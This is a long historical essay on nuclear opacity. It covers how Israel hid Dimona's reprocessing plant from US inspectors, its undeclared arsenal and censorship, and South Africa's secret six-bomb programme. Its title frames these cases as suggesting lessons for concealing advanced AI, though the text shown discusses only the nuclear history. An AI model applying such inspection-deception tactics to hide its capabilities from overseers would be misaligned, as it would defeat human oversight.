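# Nuclear Opacity in Israel and Apartheid South Africa, and What It Suggests About Concealing Advanced AI

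## What is nuclear opacity?

Israel and apartheid South Africa both built nuclear weapons without announcing them. Israel has had them since the late 1960s and has never said so, though nearly every government believes it does. South Africa completed six between 1979 and the late 1980s, dismantled them, and admitted to them in March 1993. Until then, outsiders could not be sure that it had any. *Opaque Nuclear Strategy* (Choi, 2017) calls South Africa the more peculiar case because other countries had not settled whether to count it even as a potential nuclear power.

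Nuclear opacity is a government's policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. Israel is the standard case, and the Hebrew word for the policy is *amimut*. Since the mid-1960s, as the historian Avner Cohen recounts in *Israel's NC3 Profile*, Israeli officials have answered questions with the formula that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Writers often call the policy "ambiguity," but that word better describes the uncertainty it leaves among observers. A government can be thoroughly opaque and still leave observers with little doubt that it has the weapons.

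### Deterrence without a declaration

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. According to the standard theory, which Peters-Van Essen summarises in *Opacity in an era of transparency*, deterrence is more likely to work when a state convinces its adversary that it has both the means and the intent to retaliate. An opaque government says nothing official about either. Harden (1997) notes in *Israeli Nuclear Weapons and War in the Middle East* that perfectly concealed weapons deter nobody, and gives the example of *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it.

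Opacity can deter, then, only if enough of the truth gets out by some other route, such as a leak, a foreign intelligence estimate, or a large reactor with no convincing civilian purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity* describes Cohen's view that opacity appeals to the government because it provides deterrence without the political and strategic drawbacks of disclosure. Harden doubts that this balance can last indefinitely, because a state may need to reveal a little more in a crisis to make its threat credible, and doing so repeatedly would gradually erode the secrecy.

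Four other postures resemble opacity and are easy to confuse with it.

Full secrecy means trying to keep outsiders from suspecting anything. Iraq came close to this before the 1991 Gulf War. It belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors, yet some of its most important nuclear facilities stayed unknown for months after United Nations teams began searching the country, as Cohen (1995) relates in *The Nuclear Equation in a New Middle East*. Iraq had not finished a bomb, but even a finished bomb would have deterred no one while it remained secret.

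In a bluff, a government wants rivals to believe it has weapons that it lacks. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did this in the late 1950s, when he boasted of mass-producing intercontinental missiles but had only a handful ready to fire.

Under open deterrence, a state tests a weapon, announces it and gives enemies some idea of what would bring retaliation. India adopted this approach in 1998. A year earlier, Harden had classed India with Israel as an opaque state because India's government claimed it could build nuclear weapons but denied having built them.

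A country has a latent nuclear capability if it could make a bomb but hasn't. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes how a Yugoslav general named Kukoč tried to use such a capability to deter attack. He warned that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and that other countries could prevent this by leaving it in peace. Yugoslavia had no arsenal to conceal when he made this threat.

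### What a state can leave unclear

A government with nuclear weapons can keep outsiders uncertain about whether it has them, how many and what kinds it has, and when it would use them. Israel and South Africa differ greatly on the first point, which partly determines the other two.

There is almost no doubt that Israel has nuclear weapons. Cohen dates the general acceptance of this to 1970, and a United States intelligence estimate confirmed it in 1974. The estimate has since been declassified, which the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes government records, treats as a notable exception because the US government normally declassifies nothing that implies it knows about the weapons. South Africa's capability was much less certain. Foreign governments had good grounds for suspicion from 1977, when Soviet satellites found a test site in the Kalahari desert, but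 the site did not prove that South Africa had built a bomb. The South African government also created doubt deliberately. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) outlines a strategy in which the government would at first neither acknowledge nor deny its capability, and would reveal it only if it needed to draw a stronger power into a conflict on its side. Scholars call this method catalytic deterrence.

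On numbers and types, Israel is hard to read. Published estimates run from 60 bombs to more than 400, according to Ramberg, in *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity*. The kinds of weapon are no clearer. Cohen (2008), in *Israel*, thinks that the country may have done the research for tactical weapons, meaning those for use on a battlefield, and then decided not to produce them, but he calls his own conclusions educated guesses. Outsiders could hardly count South African bombs while they were unsure that there were any. The answer turned out to be modest: six devices out of a planned seven, all of one simple design, with an expected yield of 10 to 18 kilotons each. (A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15.)

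The circumstances of use are where Israel has kept the most uncertainty. It has published no nuclear doctrine. In the mid-to-late 1960s, Cohen reports, Israeli defence thinkers identified four situations that might justify using the bomb:

- an Arab army breaking through into populated areas inside Israel's post-1949 borders
- the destruction of the Israeli air force
- devastating air attacks on Israeli cities, or chemical or biological attacks on them
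- a nuclear attack on Israeli territory

Even this short list had problems. A nuclear bomb dropped on an army already inside Israel would come too late and might kill Israelis, while one dropped on an army still approaching the border would be politically unacceptable. The same thinkers also saw that a state could hardly deter anyone with a weapon it could never acknowledge. Israel never made any of this a public commitment, so a rival still has to guess when it would use the bomb.

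South Africa's plan, by contrast, stopped at a public demonstration of the weapon, perhaps an underground test. President F. W. de Klerk said in 1993 that the government had never meant to use the bombs offensively. But he gave that explanation afterwards, and an opponent who took the weapons seriously at the time had no way of knowing it.

### Why a state might keep quiet

One reason a state stays silent about its nuclear program is fear of attack before the work is finished. Strategists distinguish between preventive and preemptive attacks. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability later. Harden's example is Israel's 1981 air raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor. Iraq had no nuclear weapon and posed no immediate nuclear threat, but Israel feared what the reactor might lead to. A preemptive attack is launched in the belief that the rival is about to strike. Harden classifies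 Israel's opening attack in the June 1967 war as preemptive, since Egypt had massed its army in the Sinai. A preventive attacker can usually wait a few months, while a preemptive attacker thinks it has only days or hours.

While a state is building a nuclear weapon, opacity may protect it by hiding the target, or at least by denying an enemy a clear justification for bombing it. Once the state might have a finished weapon, opacity can also deter an attack because the enemy has to worry about retaliation. But it could backfire if the enemy assumes the worst and attacks early, a choice that game theorists have formally modeled.

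Enemies and inspectors mostly look for fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs. Making it takes large, costly plants, which are much harder to hide than a team of bomb designers.

South Africa used uranium for its weapons. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share. By November 1979 the country's pilot plant at Pelindaba, the Y-plant, had made 55 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 per cent, enough for one device. Israel used plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor and is then chemically separated at a reprocessing plant. It built its reactor at Dimona in the Negev desert and put the reprocessing plant deep underground beside it. Cohen regards that plant as the clearest sign of how serious Israel was about building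 nuclear weapons.

The choice of material also affects how much a state gives up by not testing. Highly enriched uranium works in a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. The United States trusted this design enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full test. Plutonium needs implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core evenly from all sides, and the American designers tested that first, in New Mexico. South Africa could therefore skip a test with some confidence. Israel took more of a technical risk for political reasons. Levi Eshkol, prime minister from 1963 to 1969, forbade a full test because it would have destroyed the credibility of his pledge not to introduce nuclear weapons.

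The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, gave both governments another reason to avoid the open route. The treaty lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, though they agree not to pass them on and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members agree never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, which are accounting checks and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

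So Israel could join the treaty only by giving up its arsenal, and it has never joined. India, North Korea and Pakistan are also outside the treaty, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. South Africa joined in July 1991, when it had almost finished dismantling its bombs. It signed a safeguards agreement that September and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear materials and facilities in October. Neither country broke the treaty by building weapons, because neither belonged to it at the time.

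### The scholarly definition

Countries were traditionally considered nuclear powers once they conducted their first test, although the political scientist Jacques Hymans notes that analysts now pay more attention to earlier steps. Tests are central to the academic account of opacity because they publicly settle whether a country has nuclear weapons. Benjamin Frankel began that account in 1987, when he coined the term "opaque proliferation", and he and Cohen developed it in a 1990 article, "Opaque Nuclear Proliferation".

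Choi sets out eight steps of open proliferation, based on the American wartime programme. A state builds basic nuclear infrastructure, then plants to produce weapon-grade material, and learns to design and assemble a bomb. The fourth step is a full-scale test followed by a political declaration. The state then acquires the means of delivery, develops a doctrine, expands its arsenal to support the doctrine, and deploys the weapons. An opaque state either stops before the fourth step or skips it.

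Cohen and Frankel describe nuclear opacity by listing seven features, which Harden and Choi both repeat with small differences. An opaque state denies having nuclear weapons, does not test them, makes no direct nuclear threats, publishes no nuclear doctrine, does not deploy the weapons, and permits no open debate about them. It also keeps its nuclear organisations apart from the rest of the military and government.

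South Africa shared most of these features. It prepared two test shafts in the Kalahari but, by de Klerk's account, never carried out a nuclear test. It made no public nuclear threats and published no doctrine, although senior officials had written a secret strategy by 1978. About 1,000 people worked on the programme over its lifetime without any open debate about it. South Africa fits the denial criterion less well, since its strategy called for neither acknowledging nor denying a nuclear capability. It also came closer to deployment than the list suggests. By 1987 the state arms company, Armscor, had built a bomb that a modified Buccaneer aircraft could carry, though the bombs stayed in storage.

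South Africa fits the pattern of opacity least well on separation from the military. In 1979 the government moved the design and building of the weapons from the civilian Atomic Energy Board to Armscor, the state arms company. Cohen describes how Israel kept its project in civilian scientific hands, with a budget separate from the rest of the defence establishment.

So two states with nearly the same score on this list left the world with quite different beliefs about them. The features describe how a government behaves, but not much about what others have worked out. Harden also objects that the list combines things that can vary separately. He would use "opacity" only for a state's success in keeping its programme secret, and treat its declarations and the readiness of its weapons as separate questions. By his definition, Israel has become much less opaque since the 1960s, even though its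 official position has not changed. Cohen and most other writers on Israel use "opacity" to mean that official position.

### The two programmes by date

The Israeli dates below come mainly from Cohen and Harden, and those before 1970 are partly reconstructed because Israel has never issued an official history. The South African dates come from Barletta and Ellington, but the people involved disagree about when a project for "peaceful" explosives, supposedly for mining, became a weapons programme. De Klerk said 1974, the head of the country's Atomic Energy Corporation said 1977, and Armscor officials said 1978.

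| Date | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| After 1956 | France helps to build the Dimona reactor, in return for Israel's part in the Suez crisis | |
| 1966–67 | Plutonium separation probably begins; by Cohen's account Israel has a rudimentary weapon on the eve of the June 1967 war | |
| 1969 | Prime Minister Golda Meir and President Richard Nixon reach an understanding: the United States will tolerate an arsenal that Israel does not acknowledge | The Atomic Energy Board starts to study nuclear explosives for mining |
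| 1970–71 | Israel tells the United States that it will not join the NPT (February 1970) | Construction of the Y-plant begins (1971) |
| 1974 | A US intelligence estimate confirms that Israel has nuclear weapons | Prime Minister John Vorster approves work on explosives and a test site |
| 1977 | | Soviet satellites find the test site, and South Africa abandons it under foreign pressure |
| 1978 | | The government adopts its secret three-phase strategy |
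| 1979 | | The first device with a highly enriched uranium core is ready (November) |
| 1982 | | Armscor builds its first device |
| 1986 | Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, describes the plant to the *Sunday Times* | |
| 1989 | | De Klerk's cabinet approves dismantlement (November) |
| 1991 | | South Africa joins the NPT (10 July) |
| 1993 | | De Klerk tells parliament about the six bombs (24 March) |
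| 2000 | Israel receives the last of three German-built submarines, which analysts presume can carry nuclear weapons | |

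## How did Israel come to keep an arsenal it does not admit to?

Israel began hiding its nuclear programme years before it had any weapons. In 1955 David Ben-Gurion, who had just returned as prime minister and defence minister, ordered a secret study of whether Israel could build what it would need to make nuclear explosives. He gave the job to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the Defence Ministry. Ernst David Bergmann, who chaired the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission, wanted Israel to rely on its own scientists, but Peres wanted to buy the most complete package that a foreign government would sell. Peres got his way, according to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Avner Cohen and William Burr, 2015).

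Israel first asked the United States for help. In July 1956 Bergmann requested assistance with a 10-megawatt reactor and ten tons of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The Americans replied that a reactor capable of making plutonium would require stricter safeguards, and Israel dropped the request. In September 1956 France's atomic energy commission agreed to sell Israel a small research reactor. After the Suez war that autumn, Peres negotiated for a much larger one, comparable to the plutonium-producing G-1 reactor at Marcoule, and signed the agreement in October 1957. Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water in February 1959, after Israel promised to use it for peaceful purposes. The water came from Britain, which had bought it for its own weapons programme and no longer needed it.

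Very few people on either side knew that the French deal also allowed for a reprocessing plant, which the French firm Saint-Gobain supplied directly. Ben-Gurion also kept most of his own government uninformed. According to Cohen, he bypassed the generals, the Knesset (Israel's parliament) and nearly all of his ministers, and paid for much of the early work with money raised abroad, outside the state budget. Peres admitted decades later that this had been improper and possibly illegal.

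### The "textile factory"

In 1960 an Israeli Finance Ministry official named Addy Cohen took the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, on a helicopter tour of the Negev. One of the Americans asked about a large construction site, and Addy Cohen said it was a textile plant. He told the National Security Archive in 2015 that he had known about the secret project and made up the answer on the spot, though a relative of his wife had designed a real textile plant at Dimona. Avner Cohen and William Burr date the flight to September, but an embassy telegram from that December puts it in February. Other Israelis told American diplomats that the site was a metallurgical research facility, a weather station or part of a new university. One official admitted that it was a military installation and suggested asking the military attaché.

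The Americans learned about the reactor largely through gossip. In late July 1960 an employee of the US company that had installed a small research reactor at Soreq told the embassy that the French were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. He had heard this from an Israeli oil executive. In November Henry Gomberg, a visiting nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan, got a scientist to mention future work with gram quantities of plutonium, which alarmed the guide his hosts had provided. On 8 December American intelligence agencies concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the site.

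The Israeli ambassador, Avraham Harman, first said he knew nothing of the project when confronted with photographs. On 20 December he said it was a 24-megawatt research reactor with no connection to weapons. Ben-Gurion told the Knesset much the same that week. In private, Addy Cohen conceded to US diplomats that Israel had been "misbehaving a little" and left them with the impression that the reactor would eventually serve a weapons programme.

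President Dwight Eisenhower's advisers did not believe the new story, but they had a month left in office and did not want a public quarrel. They asked questions, urged Israel to accept IAEA inspection, and left the matter to the incoming administration. Cohen and Burr think that an earlier discovery might have ended the project, since Washington could have pressed France and Norway to withdraw. Nobody can test that, but American officials did have clues. Bergmann had mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor to an American diplomat in April 1958, and analysts assumed he meant the one at Soreq. A June 1959 memorandum about the Norwegian heavy water never got past the middle ranks of the State Department. An official inquiry in January 1961 found that the agencies could have understood the project at least a year sooner.

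### American visits to Dimona

President John F. Kennedy wanted American scientists to see the site, and the first team went in May 1961. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) reports nine visits by 1969, while Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* reports eight. No team found the reprocessing plant, which occupied six storeys underground.

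Part of the explanation is that Israel restricted American visits to Dimona. In July 1963 Kennedy warned the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that the American commitment to Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if the United States could not get reliable information about Dimona. He also asked for unlimited access, as the history website Bunk recounts. Eshkol agreed only to periodic visits. Late in 1964 the State Department asked for two full days on site, access to operating records, independent measurements and the right to trace any plutonium. Eshkol refused, saying the Americans would come as guests, not inspectors. The January 1965 team got ten hours, and its hosts ended the tour before the team had entered every building.

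Israel also staged what the visitors saw. According to Al Majalla, Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each team. The site's director, Manes Pratt, presented the reactor as a training step towards civilian nuclear power. A weapons programme would need a reprocessing plant, so the hosts also explained its apparent absence. They told the 1964 team that Israel had planned a small pilot plant but had postponed it indefinitely, and showed the visitors the empty space. Pratt told the 1965 team that the used fuel would probably go back to France, but Israel was to reprocess the reactor's core at Dimona every six months. His staff also told that team that work had slowed and budgets were uncertain. This was partly true, because Israel was considering an American-backed nuclear desalination scheme, and the slowdown made the cover story more believable.

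The evidence for these measures varies in quality. A document from the time records Eshkol telling senior ministers in September 1963 that he feared the visitors would discover the plant. The story that workers walled off the plant's elevator before each visit rests on later testimony. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) takes it from a 2024 Israeli documentary, which included posthumously released interviews with the former head of an intelligence agency that supported the programme. The best-known detail, a fake control room with misleading readings, has the weakest support, since the American journalist Seymour Hersh reported it in 1991 from anonymous Israeli sources.

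On 2 December 1960, before the first visit, an American joint committee on atomic intelligence correctly reported that the project included a plutonium separation plant. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, call this the only known American intelligence report to do so without qualification. Yet estimates for the rest of the decade treated the plant as something Israel had not yet decided on, and no released document explains why.

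That assumption made the visits more reassuring than they should have been. If Israel still had to decide on a reprocessing plant and spend two years building it, an annual tour would give enough warning. The 1966 team allowed for a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about three kilograms of plutonium since the last visit. In March 1967 the head of State Department intelligence, Thomas Hughes, passed on reports from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had finished or nearly finished a reprocessing plant at Dimona and could assemble a weapon in six to eight weeks. The ambassador, Walworth Barbour, approved of his colleagues' caution about such reports and doubted that the reactor was running "at full blast", according to documents in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. In late April another team visited Dimona and reported that Israel had no reprocessing plant there,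 finished or under construction. Israel assembled its first nuclear devices about a month later, in the crisis before the June war.

Cohen and Burr call the American failure "practically unavoidable". That seems too generous, because they argue in the same article that President Lyndon Johnson had considerable leverage over Israel and chose not to use it, and that inspections on the terms Kennedy wanted might have exposed the deception.

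### What "introduce" meant

In January 1961 Ben-Gurion told Reid that Israel had no plans to produce nuclear weapons, but he would not promise the Kennedy administration that Dimona would never serve Israel's security needs. Geronik (2018) quotes the historian Zaki Shalom's explanation that this refusal was an insurance policy. If the Americans later learned what the reactor was for, they would find it harder to accuse Ben-Gurion of deliberately deceiving them.

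Peres, by then deputy defence minister, supplied a more durable wording on 2 April 1963. He was visiting Washington when Kennedy unexpectedly received him and asked about Israel's nuclear intentions. Peres replied that Israel would not introduce nuclear weapons to the region, and certainly would not be the first to do so. He later said he had improvised the answer. Eshkol adopted it as government policy, and from 1965 Israel repeatedly gave it to the United States as a pledge.

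For several years neither government said exactly what "introduce" meant. The question became urgent in November 1968, when Israel was buying F-4 Phantom jets, which could carry nuclear bombs. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, negotiated the sale with the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, after failing to make it conditional on Israel signing the NPT. The two men disagreed over the pledge (Burr and Cohen, 2014).

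Warnke held that a country introduced nuclear weapons by possessing them, and that having all the physical components of a weapon was enough. Rabin said that, in his personal view as a military man, introduction required a nuclear test or some official public acknowledgement. Under Rabin's definition, Israel could build any number of bombs without breaking its promise, provided that it neither tested nor announced them, whereas under Warnke's it would break the promise as soon as it had the parts.

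Rabin had reason to care about the difference, because he had been chief of staff in 1967 and, according to testimony Cohen later collected from the officer in charge of weapons development, had approved a contingency plan to explode a nuclear device as a demonstration. Warnke already suspected a good deal. He told Rabin that the United States had learned "facts" about the Israeli programme that came as a shock. Rabin asked what they were, and Warnke's answer is still classified.

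Johnson told Warnke not to press the point. The letters that completed the Phantom sale let each government keep its own interpretation of the pledge, and this unresolved disagreement allowed the pledge to remain in place after Israel acquired nuclear weapons. Only a full test, which Eshkol had forbidden, would have broken it under both interpretations.

### The American policy review of 1969

Warnke stayed on for a few weeks under President Richard Nixon and warned the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, that Israel either had nuclear weapons or was very close to having them. He wanted heavy pressure on Israel, starting with an approach from the president. Laird took up the cause, and in April 1969 the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered a formal review, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40). Even its title was secret. Kissinger left out the Arms Control and Disarmament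 Agency, which would normally have taken part. Burr and Cohen suggest that he may have feared its director would side with Laird.

The State and Defense departments replied on 30 May. Both wanted Israel to sign the NPT and to give an assurance that it would not produce nuclear weapons. They differed over how hard to push:

| | How to begin | If Israel refused |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Persuasion | Toughen gradually, and warn that the weapons would strain relations and put arms supplies at risk |
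| Defense Department | More demands, made sooner and from a high level | Make clear that the existing relationship, including arms supplies, was in question |

In July the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, circulated a compromise. He and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, would meet Rabin at least twice. They would not mention the Phantoms at the first meeting. If Rabin stonewalled, they would tell him at the next that Israel's arms requests were in doubt. Packard warned Laird that the alternative was to join "a conspiracy with Israel".

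Kissinger was meanwhile considering a course that neither department had recommended. In a memorandum to Nixon dated around 19 July, he still hoped that Israel would sign the treaty and accept Warnke's definition of "introduce". But he doubted that anyone could stop the programme, and thought the United States might settle for keeping it secret. He wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", and suggested that Washington's real aim might be to keep Israel's possession of nuclear weapons "from becoming an established international fact". History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons* reports that he also warned in the memorandum that the Israelis were probably more likely than almost any other country to use their nuclear weapons. Historians do not know whether Nixon received this version or a later draft, or whether Kissinger only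 used it to prepare for a conversation.

Nixon allowed the talks with Rabin to go ahead but would not let his officials use the Phantoms as leverage. On 29 July Richardson and Packard asked Rabin what Israel meant by its pledge, whether it would sign the NPT, and what it planned to do with its missiles. Rabin gave no answers and proposed leaving the subject to Nixon and Golda Meir, who had succeeded Eshkol as prime minister and was due in Washington in September.

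### What Nixon and Meir agreed

Nixon and Meir met alone on 26 September 1969. Neither country's archives appear to contain any record of what they agreed. Barbour and Joseph Sisco, the senior State Department official for the Middle East, spent the following months trying to get the minutes Nixon had promised them. Kissinger wrote on one such request that he had "never seen" any. Another possible source is an envelope marked for the president's eyes only, which the CIA director, Richard Helms, sent Nixon earlier that month, but the file now holds the envelope without its contents.

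Historians have therefore had to infer what happened from later events. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) collects the main documents. On 7 October Rabin answered the July questions, saying that Israel would not become a nuclear power, would decide about the NPT after its election, and would not deploy strategic missiles before 1972. In November Kissinger told Nixon that the United States could now say for the record that it had Israel's assurance that it would remain "a non-nuclear state as defined in the NPT", and that this would give the administration a reason to relax its pressure.

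The assurance was weaker than the private acceptance of the treaty's central obligation that Kissinger presented it as. The treaty counted a state as nuclear only if it had exploded a nuclear device before a 1967 cut-off. Israel had not, so it would remain non-nuclear by that definition even if it stored nuclear weapons.

The American side of the arrangement is fairly well documented. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of the conversation between Nixon and Meir, Israel had no intention of signing the NPT, and the administration dropped the matter. It also ended the visits to Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them, one of whom was still trying to schedule the next visit in June. When a congressman asked about Israel's capabilities in 1975, the State Department declined to tell him what US intelligence had already concluded.

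Meir's side is mostly inferred. The Archive's editors write that later documents "suggest" she promised no test, no declaration and no visibility. Cohen lists the terms slightly differently, as not testing, not advertising the weapons and not threatening anyone with them. The reconstruction is reasonable, and nothing in the released record contradicts it. American policy clearly changed that autumn, but Israel was already behaving this way before the meeting. Its conduct after 1969 therefore fits either a bargain or a looser outcome in which Meir restated existing policy and Nixon chose to stop objecting.

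### How Israel keeps the silence at home

A promise to Washington could not by itself stop Israelis from talking about the arsenal. Military censors forbid Israeli media to state as fact that the country has nuclear weapons, so journalists attribute such claims to "foreign sources". For example, the Jerusalem Post's November 2026 article *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* calls the arsenal "suspected" and credits the details to American researchers. Israelis can thus read about the weapons in their own newspapers without those papers making a statement that readers abroad might take as confirmation.

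Israel's Atomic Energy Commission also keeps its archives completely sealed. Cohen writes on the National Security Archive website that Shalheveth Freier, a former head of the commission, told him that when war broke out in 1973, he ordered his staff to stop communicating in writing.

Civilian control of the weapons has also made them easier to hide. In 1962 Ben-Gurion gathered a few senior politicians to debate whether Israel should build its army around nuclear deterrence. Yigal Allon and Israel Galili argued for conventional forces, while Peres and others favoured nuclear ones. Ben-Gurion refused the nuclear project extra money and approved a new armoured brigade, but he let the work at Dimona continue. According to Cohen, this compromise led to the later arrangement, in which the army prepared for conventional war and the nuclear programme remained a last resort in civilian hands. Officers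 so had no need to publish a nuclear doctrine or train openly for nuclear war.

Eshkol gave the programme a more permanent structure in 1966. He publicly announced that the dormant Atomic Energy Commission would resume its work, with the prime minister as chairman, and secretly created a second body, the Scientific Authority, to run the weapons project. Israel Dostrovsky headed both. The Defence Ministry provided the Authority's budget and security, and the Authority united the Dimona centre with the weapons designers at Rafael, a defence research organisation. Cohen adds that Israel keeps the nuclear parts of its weapons physically and organisationally apart from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. The documents that established this system are still classified. Cohen pieced together his account from interviews and fragments, and he describes it as tentative and in places speculative.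 He also reports that a reform between 2007 and 2015 abolished the Scientific Authority.

Israel uses criminal law to protect the secret when an insider reveals it. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs and a description of the underground plant, which led outside experts to raise their estimates of the arsenal sharply. Before the newspaper printed the story, an Israeli agent lured him from London to Rome, where the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, abducted him. A court in Jerusalem tried him behind closed doors, convicted him of treason and espionage in 1988 and sentenced him to 18 years. He spent more than a decade of his sentence in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004 the government barred him from leaving Israel and restricted his contact with foreigners.

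The prosecution made it hard to believe that Vanunu had invented his story, since a state has little reason to imprison someone for 18 years for making something up. But the closed trial let the government punish him for revealing secrets without publicly confirming what they were. It also showed others who worked on the programme that they risked similar punishment if they disclosed its secrets.

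Cohen thinks law and diplomacy cannot fully explain the silence. He describes a taboo in Israeli society, rooted in the memory of the Holocaust, and points out that Israelis have observed it long after the arsenal stopped being a secret. He may be right, but the effect of the taboo is hard to separate from that of censorship, because someone who stays quiet out of conviction looks much like someone who stays quiet because the law requires it.

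### Olmert's slip

In December 2006 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert seemed to admit that Israel had nuclear weapons. He told a German television interviewer that Iran's ambitions were not comparable to the position of established nuclear powers, and he named Israel alongside the United States, France and Russia. The arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis wrote that week, in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *Israel's bomb*, that Olmert had in effect confirmed Israel's possession of nuclear weapons. Olmert's office denied that he had meant this and repeated the usual formula. Neither Israeli nor American policy changed.

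Foreign governments already believed what the remark implied. It could have mattered as an official acknowledgement, but Israel promptly denied that it was one, and the United States did not want to argue. By Rabin's definition, only a deliberate public declaration or a test would end the policy, so slips and even jokes would not. In July 2026, CNN reports, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu referred in a speech to a meeting about a "textile factory" with the head of the Atomic Energy Commission. A month earlier, a congressman who wants the United States to drop the pretence questioned the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, who said that most of the world assesses that Israel has the weapons.

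## What did South Africa mean to do with its secret bombs?

South Africa planned to disclose its bombs if it was losing a war, whereas Israel meant to stay silent about its own indefinitely. The South African government adopted its plan only in 1978, nine years after its scientists had begun to study nuclear explosives.

### From mining explosives to bombs

Mining was a plausible reason to start. The United States and the Soviet Union were both studying nuclear explosions for excavation, and South Africa had a large mining industry. In 1971 the minister of mines allowed secret research on "peaceful" explosives. The effort was small, according to a 1994 report by David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. J. W. de Villiers, who is widely believed to have led the work, said only three engineers did the ballistics research and theoretical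 studies of implosion. From 1972 a small team worked at Somchem, an explosives and propellant factory near Cape Town.

The team's first design used two metres of naval gun barrel to fire a 50-kilogram projectile at 300 metres a second. Robert Kelley (2020) points out in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that it was too heavy to deliver as a weapon and large even for mining. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was the only member of the IAEA's 1993 team cleared to examine the bomb designs. He considers the mining project credible for its time but thinks senior officials at the Atomic Energy Board probably had military ambitions from early on.

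Satellites exposed the Kalahari test site in 1977, before the board could test the device there without its nuclear explosive. The board built a smaller device in 1978, code-named Melba, and loaded it with highly enriched uranium the next year. To check their calculations, the engineers laid its two halves on a table beside a neutron source. One engineer used a metre stick to push the projectile half towards the other, stopping just short of a chain reaction. Melba could explode underground, but no aircraft could deliver it.

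The state arms company, Armscor, took over the work and built a plant called Circle, hidden in a hollow inside a vehicle-testing track near Pretoria. Its engineers, who had little training in physics, did not change the nuclear design and worked on making the bomb safe, reliable and deliverable. Armscor finished its first device in 1982, and a company official told Albright that it could be kicked out of the back of a plane.

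Accounts differ on how soon South Africa had more than that. In Barletta and Ellington's chronology, Armscor added a device about every 18 months from 1982. Kelley writes that a trial with a dummy bomb around 1982 revealed a serious safety defect, and that Armscor completed no usable weapon until 1988. *Revisiting South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Stricker, 2016) describes the defect in detail. Albright's 1994 report dates the first fully qualified bomb to August 1987. Kelley relies partly on memory, because the IAEA lost most of its records of the 1993 visits, but both he and Albright describe years of redesign. For most of the 1980s, then, South Africa probably had one device built for a test and few or no bombs that its air force could rely on.

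### What Pretoria feared

Until 1974 the Portuguese colonies of Angola and Mozambique, together with white-ruled Rhodesia, separated South Africa from the Black-majority states to its north. A coup in Lisbon that year ended Portuguese rule, and both colonies became independent in 1975 under governments hostile to apartheid. SWAPO, the movement fighting for Namibia's independence from South Africa, could now operate from Angola. Namibia was then called South West Africa.

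South Africa invaded Angola in 1975 to help keep the MPLA, a Marxist movement, from taking power. *Apartheid and Aggression*, a book chapter based on South African archives and interviews with former officials, finds that the country's leaders believed they had American encouragement, although how much they really had is disputed. The invasion went well at first, but within weeks 36,000 Cuban troops and 300 tanks arrived. The US Congress then banned aid to the Angolan factions, and South Africa withdrew.

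South Africa's leaders did not expect its neighbours to defeat it on their own, but they worried that the Soviet Union could send more troops and better equipment than South Africa could match. The Cuban force did eventually grow to about 50,000. South Africa also could not count on allies. The United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor in 1975, and the United Nations imposed an arms embargo in 1977. Still, an invasion of South Africa itself was a distant prospect. Major General Gert Opperman, who commanded operations in Angola, recalled that the army never expected the forces of Botswana, Zimbabwe or Mozambique to cross the border. It expected those countries to shelter saboteurs from the African National Congress (ANC), the banned anti-apartheid movement, against whom a nuclear bomb would have been useless.

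### The 1975 talks with Israel

South Africa's armed forces considered nuclear missiles before the country could make a bomb. In 1975 Lieutenant General Raymond Armstrong, the chief of the defence staff, wrote a memorandum recommending Israel's Jericho missile with nuclear warheads. P. W. Botha, then defence minister, met secretly with his Israeli counterpart, Shimon Peres, that year. Liberman (2004), in *Israel and the South African Bomb*, argues that the memorandum supports earlier interview-based accounts that Israel offered to sell the missiles, and that it adds credibility to the claim that Israel offered warheads too.

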